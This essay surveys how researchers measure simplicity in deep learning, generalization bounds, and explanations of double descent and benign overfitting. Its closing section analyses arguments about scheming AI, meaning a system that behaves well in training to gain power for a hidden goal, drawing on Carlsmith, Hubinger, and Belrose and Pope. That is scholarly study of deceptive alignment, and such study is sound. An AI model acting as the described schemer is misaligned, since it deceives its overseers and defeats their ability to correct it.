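Researchers attribute a bias towards simple functions to network architecture, gradient descent, the Bayesian posterior and short codes. But they measure simplicity in different ways, so two people who agree that training favours simple functions may be making different claims.

### Eight measures

The most precise version of capacity in classical theory is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. It is the largest number of inputs for which a class of functions can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can split three points in all eight ways, if the points don't lie on one line, but can't split any four points in all sixteen ways.

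The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Its circuit size is the number of elementary operations, such as AND and NOT, in the smallest circuit that computes it. Circuit size is different from circuit efficiency, which was proposed to explain grokking and concerns the size of the weights.

| Measure | What it describes | What it depends on | Link to generalization |
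|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | Class of functions | Which functions the class contains | Bounds the gap for every function in the class |
| Parameter norm | Parameter setting | Parameterization | Bounds for classes of small-norm settings, usually uninformative for networks that fit exactly |
| Smoothness | Function | How we measure distance between inputs | Bounds for classes of smooth functions |
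| Rank | Function written as a matrix | How we arrange the matrix | Recovery theorems, if the true matrix has low rank |
| Learning coefficient | Region around a parameter setting | Parameterization and data source | Leading term of the Bayesian prediction error as data accumulate |
| Description length | Function or parameter setting | Code, or equivalent prior | Bound for any code chosen in advance |
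| Kolmogorov complexity | Function | Programming language | Same bound, but no general method computes the exact value |
| Circuit size | Function of inputs of fixed length | Permitted operations | Bound from counting small circuits |

Two of these measures can differ between networks that compute the same function. If a rectified linear unit's incoming and outgoing weights change from 1 each to 2 and ½, the function stays the same but the sum of squared weights rises from 2 to 4.25. Replacing squares with cubes in the four-parameter network lowered the learning coefficient of the sparse truth from 1 to 5/6.

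Measures of the function itself also give conflicting rankings. The formula sin(1000x) is short, but its graph has about 159 waves between 0 and 1. A gentle curve through 50 arbitrary heights is much smoother but takes longer to describe. A function can also have a short program but need a large circuit. One example is the first function that needs at least 10,000 operations in a list of all yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, ordered by their answer tables. Such a function must exist because there are far more functions of 20 bits than circuits with fewer than 10,000 operations. A short program could find it, given enough time, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low.

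### Simple classes and simple functions

A class with one parameter can be extremely flexible. Suppose a classifier outputs yes when sin(ax) is positive, and we want it to output no, yes and no for the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Setting a = 1011π works, because the sines of 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π are negative, positive and negative. With inputs spaced this way, each further label takes one more digit in a, so the class can fit any number of labels and has infinite VC dimension. Description length, unlike parameter count, reflects this flexibility, because specifying a takes at least one bit for each arbitrary label.

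Conversely, a class made entirely of complex functions can have a low capacity. Imagine ten functions, each a random list of a million yes-or-no answers that takes about a million bits to describe. With 10,000 training examples, a standard bound says that, with 95% probability, training and test error differ by at most

√[(ln 10 + ln 20)/20,000] ≈ 0.016

in the harmful direction for all ten functions at once. The bound depends on there being only ten functions, however complicated each one is. On most problems they would all be wrong about half the time, and their training errors would reveal it.

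There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so a class that contains only functions with short programs must be small. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that such a class therefore has low capacity, but that a low-capacity class need not contain simple functions.

### The choice of language

The VC dimension doesn't depend on how we write the functions down, but description length does. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite set of hypotheses and any ordering of them, there is a programming language in which their description lengths follow that order.

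For example, take one of the random million-bit functions and define a new language in which the program "0" stands for it. Every program in the old language becomes "1" followed by its old text. The chosen function now takes one bit to describe, and every other function takes at most one bit more than before. By a well-known theorem, changing the language alters description lengths by at most a constant, but here the constant is about a million bits, while random labels for CIFAR-10 take only about 166,000 bits to describe.

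The new language's definition has to include the random function, which can make the language seem artificial. Muhlstein replies that this judgement already presupposes a language, since the definition is short when written in the new language.

In deep learning, the architecture helps determine what counts as simple, as the choice of language does when simplicity is measured by description length. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* compares a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 parameters. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network compresses better and has the better bound on test error. When the experimenters shuffle the pixels, it becomes much less compressible and its bound falls behind that of the fully connected network. The shuffle doesn't affect the fully connected network. A program could undo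 a fixed shuffle of 1,024 pixel positions using at most about 8,770 extra bits. Whether shuffled images are harder to learn from therefore depends on the network as well as the images.

### Norms that grow while rank falls

Gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution in linear regression, and many researchers hoped that it would also minimize some norm in neural networks. Razin and Cohen (2020) proved in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* that this fails even for a 2-by-2 matrix.

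The learner knows that the top-right and bottom-left entries are 1 and the bottom-right entry is 0, and has to fill in the top-left entry, w. It writes the matrix as a product of two or more weight matrices and trains them by gradient flow. The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. If the weight matrices start suitably balanced, the determinant never changes sign during training. When it starts positive, we therefore have

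w × (bottom right) > (top right) × (bottom left)

throughout. As the right side approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, w has to grow without limit. By the time the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, w is at least about 100.

The most common norms of the matrix are smallest at w = 0, and every norm goes to infinity as w does. But as w grows, the matrix also gets closer to having rank 1. Its singular values are 1 and 1 at w = 0, so it acts equally strongly in two directions, but by w = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01, and it acts almost entirely in one. Razin and Cohen conclude that gradient descent on such products may be better described as minimizing rank.

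The theorem covers only starting points with a positive determinant, which common random initializations produce half the time. Razin and Cohen's proof that training reaches a perfect fit applies only to two factors and a special starting point, though their simulations show the same growth in other cases. The result rules out the claim that implicit bias always minimizes some norm, but it doesn't contradict the formula for the four-parameter network, which has a different parameterization.

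In further experiments, Razin and Cohen found a tendency toward low rank in a type of nonlinear network. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) places this result in a wider research programme. How far the result extends to ordinary deep networks remains open.

### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that people who appeal to simplicity in deep learning change the subject without making this clear. In classical theory, a hypothesis class guarantees a small generalization gap for every possible source of data if and only if its capacity is finite, and a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. They conclude that, to get this guarantee, a learner should use a simple class or, if the class is complex, accept a worse fit in exchange for a simpler subclass.

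Neither rule assumes that the world is simple. If a simple class is wrong for a problem, the user will see the failure in its high training error. Sterkenburg argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) that this is the core justification for preferring simplicity, but that prior knowledge has to limit this preference, since a class can be too simple to contain a good function.

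Networks that fit their training data exactly often follow neither rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues find that the newer explanations have three steps:

1. The learning algorithm prefers some exact fits to others.
2. The preferred functions are simple in some sense, such as having a low norm, being smooth or having a low Kolmogorov complexity.
3. Preferring simple functions is good for generalization.

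The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, for instance, recommends choosing the smoothest function that fits the data and calls this a very pure form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the third step because they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual functions to generalization, as the classical theorem does for classes of functions. The word "simplicity" therefore makes a substantive assumption about the problem look like a familiar rule of method.

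Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that every learner needs some assumption, because no learning algorithm does well on all problems. They add that the classical theory also has to assume that the class contains a good function to explain a low test error. But it can explain a small gap between training and test error without such an assumption, whereas the newer explanations need one for that too.

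*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) supports this argument with a proof about estimates of test error that use only the function class, the training set and the learned function. If the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension of the class, every such estimate is wrong by about 12.5 percentage points or more for a large share of the combinations of algorithm and data source. This is because the same training set and learned function can arise in circumstances with different test errors, and the estimate is the same in each. A bound may still be valid everywhere and tight on natural images, but its tightness there depends on some property of the images or the algorithm.

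### The reply from compression bounds

The most promising candidate for the missing theorem is a bound that applies to individual functions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, states one for any countable set of functions. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function h satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n]

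Here n is the number of examples and P(h) is a weight assigned to h before seeing the data. A function with a k-bit description can have a weight of 2^(−k). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 8 percentage points for a 1,000-bit description and 26 for a 10,000-bit one. For the 166,000 bits needed to describe random CIFAR-10 labels, it is over 100 points, so the bound gives no information.

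Wilson therefore thinks that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Engineers can use a very flexible network if training mildly favors compressible solutions, and they can evaluate the bound using the size of the compressed file.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* applies a refined version to real networks. For a network compressed to 0.38 kilobytes (about 3,000 bits), the resulting bound guarantees an error of at most 11.6% on handwritten digits. The bound is 32.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.2% on CIFAR-10. Shuffling the CIFAR-10 labels raises it to 100%.

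Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such a bound is tight only when the data suit the chosen prior, so the link to generalization depends on an assumption about the problem. The compression paper's assumption is that real data sets contain a great deal of structure.

This answer is right about what the bound leaves unexplained, but it understates the bound's value. Anyone can check whether a network compresses, so experimenters measure the structure rather than just assume it. The second classical rule has a similar form, since it requires ranking the subclasses in advance and gives a weaker guarantee when the data need a complex one. Sterkenburg and colleagues remark that Wilson's bound is essentially an instance of the classical method. The important difference may be between preferences that come with an informative bound and those, such as low norm, that usually don't.

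The compression bounds have a further weakness, in that they favour networks with fewer parameters, although larger ones tend to generalize better.

### Three ways to close the gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues sketch three ways to justify the assumption, without endorsing any of them. The first is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too sweeping to explain much. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but then we would need independent support for that simplicity before using it to explain the success.

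The second is to say that people make the data simple when they choose, label and organize them. This is plausible for a curated collection of photographs in ten classes, but less so for internet text, where people do much less of this work.

The third approach is to defend a specific preference for a specific domain. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have distinctive statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Damien Teney and colleagues find that the bias of rectified linear networks is nearly optimal for classifying images but not for learning from tabular data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach a retreat because it gives up on a general principle.

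It is also the easiest of the three to test. The shuffled-pixel experiment destroys one kind of structure, the relation between neighbouring pixels, and shows which network relied on it. Similar experiments could test other proposed structures one at a time.

### Measures tested on thousands of networks

Another approach is to measure many trained networks and see which kind of simplicity predicts generalization. This changes the meaning of "complexity" again. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that statistical learning theory applies the term to a class, but itself uses it for any measurement of a network that describes its generalization ability. A good complexity measure in this sense predicts generalization by definition, so we need a separate argument to call what it measures simplicity.

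In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested about 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. In the main experiment, they varied seven settings, including width, depth and learning rate, and trained each network on CIFAR-10 to about the same loss. They scored each measure by how well it ranked the networks by generalization gap, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for chance and −1 for a reversed one. Rankings are a sensible choice because, as *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) observes, any rescaling that preserves the order gives an equivalent measure.

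| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Bound based on the largest singular value of each layer | −0.54 |
| Estimate of VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 |
| Path norm, which combines the weights along every route through the network | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 |
| True gap with random errors of about two percentage points | 0.71 |

The VC dimension has a negative score because the larger networks generalized better. Sharpness, which here measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error, had the highest score. But a measure based only on each network's depth would have scored 0.36, nearly as much as the path norm. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in one setting at a time. In that comparison, the depth-only measure scored 0.11, the path norm 0.31, and sharpness 0.52.

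*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects that averages like these can hide complete failures. It tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments and looked at each measure's worst case. For every measure, at least one change to the training set-up always moved the gap in the opposite direction to the one the measure predicted. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of adding training data, but none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth.

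Dziugaite and colleagues also show why a measure that predicts generalization may not cause it. For a linear classifier that maximizes the margin, one bound on test error grows in proportion to the norm of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times larger but doesn't change the classifier's answers. The final norm therefore doesn't cause the classifier to generalize, although a preference for small norms during training may have led to a good boundary.

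Zhang and Louis found that small changes to training can greatly change a network's path norm, a measure of its complexity. They trained a 50-layer network on Fashion-MNIST and measured its path norm as they added data. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily. With the optimizer Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and had no steady trend. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it above 100,000 for small data sets. Test error barely changed between the three versions.

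Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should depend on the optimizer when the optimizer changes which function the network learns, but not when the predictions stay essentially the same. They also found that a PAC-Bayes measure that many researchers consider among the best gave almost identical values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the three datasets differ greatly in difficulty.

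### Verbal and substantive disagreements

To test whether a disagreement about simplicity is verbal, we can replace "simple" with the name of a measure. In the four-parameter network with a starting value of 1, an implicit bias researcher could say that training picks a fit close to the simplest one, (0.4, 0.8), which has the smallest Euclidean norm. A compression theorist could disagree, since (0, 1) has a shorter code. Once they name their measures, both can accept that training picks a fit close to the one with the smallest norm and that (0, 1) has a shorter code.

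Disputes over whether the learning coefficient or the norm is the true measure of complexity are also just about words if each side is only describing a solution. In other cases, different words refer to the same quantity. In the kernel account, "smooth" often means having a low norm, as defined by the kernel. Free energy equals the length of the Bayesian mixture code when the prior and data are the same.

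In Razin and Cohen's example, the difference between preferring a small norm and preferring low rank is substantive because the two preferences lead to different values for the missing entry. Minimizing a common norm sets the entry to 0, while seeking low rank makes it keep growing. Any two accounts differ substantively when their measures order the exact fits differently and, under each account, training follows that account's measure. Experimenters can then construct a problem where the preferred fits differ and see which one training reaches.

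Wilson disagrees with Sterkenburg and colleagues partly about what counts as an explanation. Both sides accept the same inequality and agree that it is informative only when the data suit the prior. Wilson is satisfied with a bound that correctly describes how compressible networks generalize, while Sterkenburg and colleagues also want to know why the preferred functions are the right ones for the data. Choosing a definition can't settle that question, because it is about the world.

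## Double descent and benign overfitting under competing explanations

Belkin's advice to choose the smoothest exact fit comes from work on double descent, which researchers explain in several ways. Statistics textbooks draw test error as a U-shaped curve. As a model gains parameters, its error first falls, because it can represent more of the pattern in the data, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Test error peaked at that threshold and then fell again, usually below the bottom of the U. They named this shape double descent, although *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists related work going back to 1989.

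### The curve in experiments

In their main example, Belkin and colleagues trained two-layer networks with fixed random first layers on 10,000 handwritten digits. When many exact fits existed, they chose the one with the smallest norm. The network with 10,000 features, just enough for an exact fit, could not classify new digits at all. Accuracy improved as they added more features, and an infinitely wide network did best.

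When training changes every layer, the threshold also depends on the number of outputs. A network with ten outputs and 4,000 training digits reached it at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. By the same count, the threshold for the CIFAR-10 training set is 500,000 parameters, and the networks in the random-label experiment had 2.4 to 3.5 times as many. For ImageNet, it would be about a billion. Many ImageNet networks are smaller, so Belkin and colleagues think the old U-shaped curve describes them better.

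The peak is easy to miss because it covers a narrow range of sizes and because penalizing large weights or stopping training early flattens it.

### An exact calculation

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the peak in linear regression. Suppose there are n examples and d uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, with g = d/n. The true coefficients have squared length r, and the noise has variance s. Training finds the least-squares fit or, if many fits are exact, the one with the smallest norm. The excess error is the average squared error on new examples minus the noise variance s.

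A single training example shows why extra inputs help. If its inputs are x and its noise is ξ, the noise shifts the fitted coefficients by ξx/|x|². The squared length of this shift is ξ²/|x|², which for Gaussian inputs averages s/(d − 2). This average is s with 3 inputs and s/10 with 12, because the fit spreads the same noise over more coefficients. For n examples the average is sn/(d − n − 1), which tends to s/(g − 1) as n and d grow with d/n fixed at g. Close to the threshold, the training inputs hardly vary in some direction, so the fit needs very large coefficients to reproduce the noise there.

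Extra inputs also have a cost. As in the earlier regression example, the fit can capture only n of the d dimensions, so it misses a share 1 − 1/g of the true coefficients' squared length. The excess error is therefore

sg/(1 − g) for g below 1, and r(1 − 1/g) + s/(g − 1) for g above 1.

The table gives the values for r = s = 1. The last column is for ridge regression with the best possible penalty. In this example its excess error is (√(1 + 4g²) − 1)/(2g).

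| g | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Excess error | Squared norm of the fit | Excess error with best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

The second descent here achieves little, because none of the exact fits does better than always predicting zero, which would give an excess error of 1. The first descent is missing because even the smallest model includes every input that matters. Hastie and colleagues recover it by leaving out some relevant inputs. In another version, each input is a noisy measurement of a few hidden quantities, and the error keeps falling however many inputs they add.

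The ridge column has no peak. If the true coefficients are Gaussian, the best ridge fit is also the mean of the Bayesian posterior with the correct prior and noise level. Gradient descent run to an exact fit on the same data does have a peak, so a theory of the posterior can't explain the peak by itself unless it assumes that the training labels contain almost no noise.

### Noise that does no harm

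The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimate that "we probably understand about 95% of double descent", but treat fitting noise as a separate, harder question. Overfitting is benign when a model reproduces noisy training answers exactly and still predicts nearly as well as possible. This can't happen when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. At g = 1,000, the noise adds only 0.001s to the error, but the fit misses 99.9% of the signal.

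Inputs of unequal variance can solve the problem. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, put the variances in decreasing order, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, and define two effective ranks for those after the kth:

ρₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)/vₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)²/(vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of inputs left. They are smaller if a few inputs dominate. Let k be the smallest number for which ρₖ is at least a certain constant times n. The noise then adds about

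s(k/n + n/Rₖ)

to the error, up to constant factors. With the largest variance set to 1, overfitting is benign if k/n, n/Rₖ and ρ₀/n all shrink to zero as n grows. The last condition protects the signal.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten strong inputs of variance 1 and a million weak ones of variance 0.00001, and that only the strong inputs affect the answer. Then k is 10 and R₁₀ is a million, so the noise adds about 0.011s. The weak inputs have a total variance of 10. Together they act like a small ridge penalty that shrinks the strong coefficients by about 1%, but the fit still passes through every noisy answer.

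Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) review such results in *Deep learning* and describe fits like this as the sum of a simple part and a spiky part. In the example, the simple part is an ordinary regression on the ten strong inputs. The spiky part uses the weak inputs to fit what that regression leaves over. Its contribution has a standard deviation of about √s at a training example, roughly the full noise, but only about 0.03√s at a new example.

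They call the ridge-like effect self-induced regularization and distinguish it from the optimizer's implicit bias. The ridge-like effect comes from the variances of the inputs, whereas the implicit bias leads gradient descent to the solution with the smallest norm.

The conditions are demanding when the list of variances is infinite and doesn't change with n. Variances that fall as 1/k² shrink too fast and those that fall as 1/k have an infinite sum, but a rate in between, such as 1/(k log² k), works. Bartlett and colleagues find that benign overfitting is much easier to achieve with finitely many input dimensions, if their number grows faster than n. They caution that the theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, even in the kernel regime, because it requires independent components that the network's features don't have.

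### How much depends on the optimizer

Gradient descent favours the ℓ2 norm here, but other optimizers can favour other norms. In some settings Adam selects the exact fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm, which is the absolute value of the largest coefficient. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) studies the family of ℓp norms, which add up the pth powers of the coefficients' absolute values and take the pth root.

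They prove that overfitting can be benign for every p above 1, under conditions broadly like those for ℓ2. The conditions get stricter as p approaches 1. With 1,000 examples, the number of weak inputs must far exceed 1,000 for p = 2 and about 32,000 for p = 1.5.

At p = 1 the result can fail completely. If each input has a fixed size and a random sign, the excess error can grow in proportion to s log n. Earlier work had proved benign overfitting for the ℓ1 norm with Gaussian inputs, so the shape of the input distribution matters as well as its variances. In a small experiment with 75 noisy examples and 2,000 inputs, the ℓ1 fit was clearly worse than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ fits, even though the target depended on only one input and an ℓ1 preference is supposed to suit sparse targets.

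The starting values of a large diagonal linear network determine whether it reaches the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 fit, so changing only those values could make its overfitting harmful or harmless on the same data. The optimizer and the data are separate causes of harmless overfitting, and changing either one can make it harmful.

### Comparing the explanations

In the variance explanation, the peak comes from noise in the training labels, which the fit magnifies near the threshold. Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to norm, because a larger class of functions contains exact fits with smaller norms. When they fitted ten points on a line, increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm from about 695 to 159 and made the curve smoother. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, say that the total number of parameters is the wrong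 quantity for the horizontal axis, because the number a model effectively uses stops rising. Wilson says that double descent and benign overfitting don't need a new theory, since simple linear models show both and older frameworks explain them.

| Pair | Relation |
|---|---|
| Variance and effective parameters | Same cause under two names, for linear fits |
| Variance at the threshold and effective ranks | Different parts of the curve: the peak, and the region far beyond it |
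| Variance and small norm | Agreement near the peak; conflict if a smaller norm is supposed to guarantee a smaller error |
| Effective parameters and exact fitting | Real conflict over what starts the second descent |
| Wilson's bounds and the other explanations | Different outputs: an upper bound, and a calculation of the average error |

The first pair follows from a definition. A linear fit's prediction is a weighted sum of the n training answers, and Curth and colleagues define the fit's effective number of parameters as n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over inputs. If the fit averages the k nearest examples, each weight is 1/k and the effective number is n/k. If the training answers contain independent noise of variance s, the noise gives each prediction a variance of s times its sum of squared weights. So the effective number on new inputs is n/s times the error from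 noise. In the table above, with 1,000 examples, the effective number is about 10,000 at g = 1.1 but 111 at g = 10, where the model has 10,000 actual parameters.

We can also fold the curve by hand. If e is the effective number divided by n, the excess error past the threshold is

r/(1 + e) + se

which is U-shaped in e when r is greater than s. The peak disappears, but the effective number still doesn't determine the error. Models below the threshold lie on a different line, se. In the table, g = 0.5 and g = 2 both have e = 1, but their errors are 1 and 1.5.

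Norm and variance are harder to separate near the peak, since both the squared norm and the error contain the term s/(g − 1). Farther from the peak, the norm can fall while the error rises. With r = 5 and s = 1, raising g from 1.8 to 10 cuts the squared norm from 4.0 to 0.6 but increases the error from 3.5 to 4.6, so a small norm isn't enough for a low error. This doesn't refute Belkin and colleagues, who add features while keeping the task the same. In Hastie and colleagues' model, adding inputs also changes the task, because it spreads the true coefficients over more inputs. However, Belkin and colleagues' supporting theorem assumes data without noise, so it can't explain a peak that noise causes.

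The dispute over exact fitting is real, and Curth and colleagues tested it experimentally. Belkin and colleagues had also found double descent in decision trees. They added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged increasing numbers of trees. When Curth and colleagues varied leaves and trees separately, each produced an ordinary error curve with no second descent. They could also move or remove the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

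Curth and colleagues did the same for regression. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm fit is equivalent to compressing the inputs to n dimensions without using the target values, then fitting n coefficients. More inputs improve the compression but don't add coefficients to fit. By separating these two steps, they produced several peaks in one curve and showed that, at least in these models, a second descent can occur without the model ever fitting the training data exactly.

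Their approach also suggests why statisticians didn't notice the second descent for so long. Statisticians often tested a model on new outputs for the training inputs. A model that fits the training data exactly repeats the old noisy outputs, so its expected squared error on that test is twice the noise variance, however many parameters it has.

Curth and colleagues leave neural networks for future work. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) argues that testing the variance explanation in neural networks requires measuring variance separately, since total error can fall while variance is still rising. Its author wasn't looking for a peak, but several of the variance plots seem to show one.

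### What Wilson's bounds cover

Wilson unites these phenomena under the idea of a soft inductive bias, a preference for some functions that doesn't rule out the others. The minimum-norm rule is an example. The idea describes what the linear models have in common, but doesn't predict where the peak falls or when noise is harmless.

The bounds can be too loose to guarantee benign overfitting. Suppose noise flips 10% of yes-or-no labels at random, and a network fits every label, including the flipped ones. Any code chosen in advance needs at least 0.47 bits per label on average to describe the flips. With that description length, Wilson's bound can't guarantee a test error below about 40%, and a sharper version for exact fits can't guarantee one below about 28%. Benign overfitting would mean an error close to 10%, the rate for the best possible classifier.

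A bound of this kind can get close to 10% for a simpler classifier that ignores the flips. It can explain what Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call the simple part of the fit, but explaining why the spiky part does no damage takes something like the effective-rank argument. The bounds and the rank conditions are therefore compatible, but Wilson's claim that existing frameworks already explain benign overfitting is too strong if it rests on the bounds alone.

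### Whether the puzzle is worth solving

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that puzzles like double descent and grokking deserve explanations of their own. They point out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and that ordinary regularization removes it. They see little value in an explanation that fits one curiosity and predicts nothing else. As a parody, they "explain" both double descent and grokking by the number of a network's parameters that are prime after rounding, which tracks test performance in both of their examples.

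They still see value in such puzzles as tests of broad theories. Double descent, for example, led researchers to re-examine the trade-off between underfitting and overfitting. They answer the objection that nobody can predict which theories will be useful by arguing that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one.

The parody is easy to tell apart from the serious explanations without considering usefulness. Rounding to a different precision changes the number of primes but not the network's predictions, so the primes can't be the cause. The variance explanation implies that a ridge penalty should remove the peak, and it does. Usefulness is a good reason to study an explanation, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is true.

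Lessons from narrow models can also apply broadly. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work by Hastie and colleagues, mostly on linear regression, to support the claim that regularization removes double descent. This narrow setting makes it possible to calculate norm, noise and error separately and see where they diverge.

Their complaint that researchers rarely compare explanations is more persuasive. Curth and colleagues describe their analysis as "complementary" to the earlier work on linear regression. The description is fair for the experiments that moved the peak, but in minimum-norm regression their effective number of parameters is the variance from that earlier work multiplied by a constant.

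## What arguments about the goals of trained AI systems assume

Researchers have also used double descent as evidence in a debate about AI safety. Suppose a company trains an AI system to be helpful, and it behaves well in every test. The system may have the goal its designers intended. Or it may have a different goal, and behave well because it has worked out that doing so during training will give it more power to pursue that goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this second kind of system a schemer. He puts the chance of getting one at about 25%, assuming standard training of a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than people and knows it is in training. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

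Hubinger (2022) explains in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that behaviour during training can't distinguish a competent schemer from a helpful system, because both act the same way. Which one training produces therefore depends on inductive bias.

### Counting goals

Hubinger illustrates the counting argument with three people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to find out what the Bible says and do it. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows it to stay out of hell. There is only one way to share all of God's values, while Pascal could want almost anything and still have the same reason to obey. If more of the possible systems resemble Pascal, training will probably produce a system like him.

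Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that fits those 992 can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, so almost all such functions are useless on new problems, yet the network generalizes.

They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours one over another. The probabilities it gives depend on how we list the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The question has no answer until we specify how to pick the chord. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends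 at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random within the circle.

Training selects a neural network's goals, so a count of possible goals must weight them in a way that matches how training selects. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings. Counting parameter settings therefore need not predict overfitting, and the volume experiments suggest that these counts explain much of networks' success. This answers the parody but makes the original argument harder to support. Its defenders would have to show that schemers fill more of the parameter space than systems with the intended goal do, but the existing methods for large networks measure only the region around one network at a time.

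Networks' success on new data doesn't rule out schemers either. An overfitted network does one thing on the training examples and something unrelated elsewhere, whereas a schemer pursues the same goal throughout and only its opportunities change. A bias towards applying learned patterns to new cases could preserve a schemer's goal as well as a non-schemer's.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that we can count goals at all. The argument seems to treat a system as a general planner that can be given any goal, which Hubinger does too, though he regards it as a simplification. Belrose and Pope instead expect networks to learn many habits tied to particular contexts, because a general planner would have to keep a great deal of information that is useless for its current goal. For them, a goal is a summary of behaviour. If they are right, there may be no list of goals to count, but habits that produce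 the same behaviour on the training data can still produce different behaviour elsewhere. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, uses a description that avoids the dispute because it refers only to computations that influence a model's actions and that gain or lose influence during training.

### Simplicity and speed

Hubinger's simplicity argument compares how many bits it takes to describe different systems. Any capable system needs a model of the world and a way of planning, so he assumes that these take the same number of bits in every system and compares only the goals. A description of the intended goal has to specify everything the designers want. A schemer needs only a simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because it can work out what the designers want as it runs. Its advantage therefore grows as the designers' wishes get more complicated.

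Like the compression account, this argument relies on description length, so it depends on the language in which descriptions are written. Carlsmith thinks discussions of simplicity in this debate are often too vague. In an online discussion, Belrose expected networks' bias towards simple functions to have nothing to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

Carlsmith also points out that the saving is limited, because a schemer has to understand honesty and human values in detail to imitate a system that cares about them. Both systems therefore store these concepts and differ only in which concept they point to as the goal. Even a small difference could matter, though. If the schemer's pointer takes 5 bits and the intended one takes 25, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit favours the schemer's goal by about a million to one. Whether training has such a steep preference can't be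 determined by choosing a language, because it is a fact about training.

Belrose and Pope parody this argument too. In their parody, a bias towards simplicity should cause overfitting, because an overfitted network could follow the very simple rule of giving the same answer to everything outside the training set. This parody is weaker than the first, because such a network would also have to store the training answers and a way to recognize the training inputs, which can take far more bits than the rule for addition.

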